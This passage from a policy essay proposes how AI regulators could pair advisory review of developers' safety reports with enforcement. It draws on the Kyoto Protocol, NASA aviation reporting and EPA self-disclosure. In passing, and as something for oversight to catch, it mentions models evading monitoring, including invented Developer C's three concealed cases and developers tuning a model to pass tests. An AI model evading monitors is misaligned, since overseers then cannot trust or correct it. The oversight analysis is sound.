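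Few people have used the record in this way so far. Cogswell (2026) notes in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* that the public questioning of governments has received little attention. In AI, outsiders can use the record only where developers have to publish it, as in California, where the Midas Project used it.

A written record of a developer's answers to reviewers can make concealment riskier over time. If a developer states in writing that it found no sign of a problem, testimony from a former employee or evidence from a lawsuit may contradict it years later. That raises the chance of discovery even if the reviewers never suspected anything. But the record also gives the developer a reason to tell reviewers less. If its lawyers expect a court to read the answers one day, the developer has more to gain by leaving out a failed test, because an honest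 account could be used against it.

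## Combining facilitative review with enforcement

A regulator has three ways to balance candour against deterrence. It can let the reviewers who advise developers also refer them for penalties, assign advice and referrals to different people, or do without penalties, as governments did in the Paris Agreement. Regulators of carbon trading, aviation and factory pollution have all combined help with penalties.

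### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* makes the best-known case for combining persuasion with enforcement. It describes a regulator's tools as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. Above it are warnings, then fines, and at the top are drastic penalties such as the loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up only if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down once it does.

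The argument for starting with persuasion is that the regulator cannot tell in advance which companies made a mistake and which are cheating. Persuasion takes few resources and works on companies that made a mistake, whereas an immediate fine may make a willing company resentful. Cheating companies reveal themselves by ignoring the advice, though waiting for this causes some delay. In *Responsive Regulation*, on his own website, Braithwaite adds that companies cooperate more readily at the persuasion stage if they know the regulator can escalate.

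The regulator needs a range of penalties for this to work. If it can only ban a model, no developer will believe it would do so over a missing margin of error. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, therefore recommends that regulators use persuasion while keeping severe penalties and "a hierarchy of lesser sanctions" in reserve. The EU AI Office has a similar range, from dialogue through formal requests to fines and recalls. California has few options between reading a report and suing for up to $1 million.

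The obvious objection is that companies hide problems from anyone who can punish them. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a reporting rule, and the fine is $10 million. If the regulator has a 40 per cent chance of finding out, silence costs the developer $4 million on average. It will own up only if the penalty for doing so is lower:

penalty after admission < chance of discovery × full penalty

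Kaplow and Shavell analyse this kind of bargain in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The authority saves the cost of tracking down violators who come forward, and those violators exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. Reducing the penalty to just under $4 million also leaves the expected cost of a breach about the same, so it need not encourage carelessness.

But the discount has to grow as discovery becomes less likely. At a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the developer will accept a penalty of no more than $1 million for disclosing a problem, and if nobody else would ever find out, it will accept none. Full protection therefore makes most sense for the facts that reviewers are least able to find for themselves, such as a monitoring failure that left no trace in the report.

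### Cautious estimates under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol limited developed countries' emissions in 2008–2012 and let them trade allowances, so a country could profit from a faulty inventory. If an estimate was missing or broke the guidelines, and the country did not fix the problem, the expert reviewers could use their own estimate instead.

UNFCCC's *Technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005) sets out the steps. The team sent the country a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date. The country then had six weeks to reply and supply any revised estimates the team requested. If a problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate a replacement estimate, usually with the simplest international method. The country then had four weeks to accept or reject it.

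The team then multiplied its estimate by a factor that made it less favourable to the country. The factor depended on how uncertain emissions of that kind are. Each case in the table starts from a basic estimate of 100 kilotonnes.

| Missing estimate | Adjusted figure for the baseline year | Adjusted figure for a year covered by the target |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from cement | 94 | 106 |
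| Methane from the digestion of cattle and other livestock | 89 | 112 |
| Methane from oil and gas | 73 | 137 |

Both changes hurt the country because most targets were a percentage of baseline emissions. A lower baseline meant a smaller allowance, and a higher estimate of later emissions used up more of it. A country could avoid the loss by producing a proper estimate of its own. Nobody had to prove bad faith, and the reviewers did not have to find the true figure.

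An AI regulator could use the same device for training computation. If the developer of the invented model just below the EU threshold could not document which operations were exempt, the regulator would count everything in the developer's hardware records and treat the model as above the threshold. For safety tests, the regulator could assume that a model has a dangerous ability until the developer shows that it tried seriously to draw it out. Either presumption would need a legal basis, and the developer would need a way to contest it, as countries had.

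### Greece's suspension in 2008

The Kyoto Protocol assigned advice and punishment to separate branches of its compliance committee. According to UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the facilitative branch gave advice and arranged assistance, while members of the enforcement branch had to have legal experience. Each branch had ten members. Reviewers could not penalise a country, but they could record a "question of implementation", meaning an unresolved problem with a mandatory rule. The committee's leaders then decided which branch should take it.

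Greece was the first country the enforcement branch declared in breach, as ENN's *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* reported. The Greek government had paid the National Observatory of Athens to compile its inventory. The contract ran out in early 2007, and Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year* says the environment ministry did nothing to keep the work going. When reviewers examined the Greek system that year, they could not meet the staff who were taking over. The inventory was due on 15 April and arrived on 23 November.

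The case reached the committee at the end of December 2007. The enforcement branch heard Greece in March and took advice from four inventory experts, two of whom had been on the review team. On 17 April, the branch adopted the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) by eight votes to one. Greece lost access to carbon trading and had three months to submit a plan for maintaining its inventory through staff changes. Greece had promised to submit its next inventory on time, but the branch replied that punctuality alone did not show that the system worked.

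A new review team visited Greece and reported in October that the old contractor had handed over all its data, that ministry staff had deputies, and that the ministry now kept its own archive. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008) described the new inventory as "a considerable improvement on previous submissions" and restored Greece's trading rights on 13 November, almost seven months after the suspension.

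Greece quickly repaired its reporting system. The suspension probably helped, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Greece had already described substantial progress at the March hearing. The evidence is also limited to staffing, records and reviewers' assessments of the inventory's quality. Nobody compared the new figures with atmospheric measurements.

Portugal's Paris reviewers could answer a similar loss of staff only with an encouragement.

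The Greek case also suggests that the threat of enforcement may make governments less candid. Energia.gr reports that officials avoided direct answers when the UN asked for the names of those in charge. Perhaps nobody knew, but a government that fears a referral has reason to be evasive. Two reviewers also later advised the enforcement branch, so help and punishment were not fully separate.

Kyoto's penalty for excess emissions was less convincing. A country that overshot its limit by 10 million tonnes would lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol. An AI developer can escape EU law only by giving up the European market, which is much more expensive than leaving a treaty.

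### Aviation reports that go to NASA

American aviation separates the two roles more thoroughly. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems in confidence, including their own mistakes. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish the people who submit them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. According to NASA, the system's staff include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics.

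FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) contains two different protections, which are easy to confuse.

One protection covers the report itself. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for it and may not use it, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

The other covers the penalty when the FAA learns of a violation from some other source. It may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the person meets four conditions:

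- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA the next day. If the FAA finds the same error in radar data, it can record a violation but cannot suspend the pilot's licence. A pilot who left the assigned altitude on purpose could lose the licence, though the FAA would have to prove the case without the report.

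The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The programme began in 1975, and its record has probably done as much as the legal text to persuade pilots that reporting is safe.

An AI version could have a government AI security institute receive reports of near misses from developers and their employees. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might drift off their altitude. Only a handful of companies train leading models, so engineers could often guess whose model had evaded which monitor. Protection would therefore have to depend more on the legal bar on using the report. The exclusion of accidents is also worth copying, so an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which affected another company, should go to the regulator in full.

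### Companies that disclose their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a different arrangement. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) examines the agency's Audit Policy, under which companies that find their own violations and disclose them directly to the EPA receive lighter penalties.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to police themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators shifted inspections away from these companies, and the improvement suggests that this trust was generally justified. However, an earlier version of the study found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems.

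In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when such promises are more than symbolic. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Factories with poor compliance records were again less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

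Companies chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may have come from careful managers who would have cleaned up anyway. Still, the findings fit a sensible approach in which regulators scrutinise everyone but seldom mention fines to those who are cooperating. This is compatible with the enforcement pyramid as long as developers know the powers exist and reviewers do not threaten to use them in meetings.

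The findings give less support to the AI Office's decision to spare some developers its first formal safety questions because they were already in close dialogue with it. Cooperation is a reasonable basis for lighter treatment only if the developer's record is good. A developer that discloses the same kind of failure for the third time has been candid, but it has not shown that it can fix the problem.

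### Holding up a launch in China

The strongest enforcement tool of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is its ability to delay a launch. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, they wait for the filing to be accepted before a full launch. Companies may do the assessment themselves. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Officials also put questions to the model. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

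The company loses revenue every week it waits, so it has a strong reason to answer questions promptly, and officials can press for changes without first proving a violation in court. Reviewers in Europe and California have no comparable power over a release.

The same power gives the company a reason to present its model in the best light. Much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content, and a developer can train a model to pass that kind of test without making it safer in other respects. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so they would not cover incidents during testing like those of July 2026. A routine hold on every launch would make it hard for reviewers to be trusted advisers. Most of the benefit would remain if the power were limited to delaying a release while a finding that could overturn the safety case is unresolved.

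### Rules for escalating a finding

These examples suggest a design in which reviewers advise, separate officials punish, and fixed rules determine when a case passes from the reviewers to the officials. The details below are proposals, and a regulator could reasonably choose other time limits.

**Protected admissions.** A developer deserves protection for an honest mistake if it discloses the mistake within ten working days of discovering it and corrects the report. Enforcement officials should not be able to use the admission as evidence, although they could act on evidence they obtained elsewhere. As in aviation, protection should not extend to incidents that harmed somebody. It should also lapse if the developer repeats the mistake. Protection should cover only the penalty, so the developer still has to install stronger safeguards if the corrected figure shows that a model needs them.

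**Failures without protection.** Three kinds of conduct would make advice pointless if the regulator excused them:

- not filing a required report;
- making a statement that the developer knows to be false;
- ignoring a finding.

A developer that disputes a finding and gives reasons has not ignored it. Some findings will be wrong, and without this distinction reviewers could punish developers for disagreeing with them.

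METR's severity grades, which depend on how much an issue could change a report's conclusion, are a good basis for deadlines. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries had six weeks to respond to a list of problems.

| Severity of the finding | Time to resolve it | If it is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The next report | Reviewers repeat it and publish how long it has been open |
| Significant | Six weeks | The regulator substitutes a cautious assumption, and reviewers refer the finding |
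| Critical | Before release, or ten working days if the model is already in use | Immediate referral and, where the law allows, a hold on release |

Reviewers should have to refer a finding to enforcement officials once its deadline passes, and the officials would then decide whether to proceed. If referral were optional, reviewers could use it as a bargaining chip, and the developer would treat every conversation as a negotiation. Kyoto's procedures gave the relevant branch three weeks, or two in urgent cases, to reject questions that were trivial, unfounded or unsupported by enough information.

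The officials should receive the finding and the report, but not the developer's protected answers. That means asking for some documents twice, which is a real burden for a small office. The EU could reduce this burden by having the Scientific Panel's outside experts review reports while the AI Office's staff handle enforcement. In California, one agency already reads incident reports while another sues developers.

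A regulator should not have to work through the steps in order. If it has clear evidence that a developer lied, it should not have to offer help first. A compliance committee under the Convention on Biological Diversity reviewed how environmental treaties deal with breaches. It found that several start with help and list their measures in order of severity, but it advised against making that order mandatory.

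The regulator should publish each finding, its status and age, and the developer's reply, after removing trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It should also publish every enforcement decision with reasons, including decisions not to proceed, as the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had to. For protected admissions, it could publish an annual count by type, because there are so few developers that even a short anonymous description might identify the company.

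### Three invented cases

Developer A reports that its model succeeds at 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Four days later, an engineer notices that the figure came from an earlier version of the model. The released version scored 35 per cent. A tells the reviewers that afternoon and sends a corrected report. The admission is protected, and the reviewers only advise A to record the model version automatically. If 35 per cent puts the model in a higher tier of A's own safety framework, A must apply that tier's safeguards at once, but it pays no fine for the original error.

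Developer B reports that its model solved 60 per cent of a set of virology questions but does not say how many attempts it allowed per question. When the reviewers ask for the number, B promises to include it in its next report but does not. The reviewers then grade the finding as significant, because B's claim that the model is safe to release depends on the model having had several attempts, and give B six weeks to respond. B does not reply. The regulator then assumes a single attempt, the assumption that implies the greatest capability for that score, and the reviewers refer the case. Enforcement officials demand the test logs. If B hands them over promptly, a modest fine for ignoring the finding is enough. B may simply have been disorganised, but by this stage obtaining the number matters more than knowing why B left it out.

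Developer C states that it knows of no case in which its model evaded monitoring. A former employee later gives the regulator an internal message describing three such cases, addressed to the executive who signed the report a week later. The reviewers refer the matter the same day, without another round of questions, because asking C to explain would give it time to prepare a story. Officials obtain the monitoring logs and interview the executive. It is difficult to prove that the executive knew about the cases. If the executive never opened the message, the statement was false but not knowingly so, and C's real fault was letting one person sign without checking with the monitoring team. If the executive had read it, C should face the heaviest penalty of the three developers, even if the three cases turn out to be harmless.

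If C confessed to its reviewers after learning about the former employee, it should get a small reduction at most. The former employee's message came from outside the review, so officials could use it regardless of what C had told the reviewers. A large reduction for late confessions would also encourage developers to wait and see whether anyone talks.

### Capture and unused powers

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which scholars call capture. Facilitative review is especially vulnerable to capture because the same few experts and safety teams meet every year, often confidentially, and a reviewer who likes a team can easily justify giving it more time.

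Fixed deadlines help because the reviewer has to explain any extension. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public interest groups a role in regulation, so that someone besides the company and the regulator follows each case. In AI, a few outside groups with security clearance could see the list of open findings and ask why officials had not acted on one. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports a similar suggestion from Short, who sees activists as another source of surveillance. Such groups have their own interests and may press for a penalty because it makes news, so they should be able to demand an explanation but not decide the case. Under the Kyoto Protocol, any country could raise a question about another if it supplied evidence. Rival AI developers would be well qualified to raise such questions about each other, but they would also be strongly tempted to abuse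 the process.

The opposite danger is that a regulator never uses its powers and developers stop believing in them. A simple statistical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how quickly this could happen. Someone who starts with no idea whether the regulator will act, and then sees it let *n* known breaches pass, should put the chance of action next time at:

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Before any breach, a developer would put the chance of being fined for a known breach at one half, so a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million. After eight breaches without action, the chance falls to one in ten and the expected cost to $1 million, although the law has not changed. Real developers know more about their regulator than the formula assumes, and a single large fine would change their view faster than the formula implies.

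Small measures are the best protection against enforcement powers falling into disuse, because a regulator can use them often. Replacing an undocumented figure with a cautious one, or publishing how long a finding has been open, takes no political courage and shows every developer that deadlines will be enforced. A regulator that had not issued even a fine in ten years would find it much harder to order its first recall.

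Enforcement officials may also be silent because developers are complying. Outsiders can tell only if the regulator publishes how many breaches it found as well as how many it punished.
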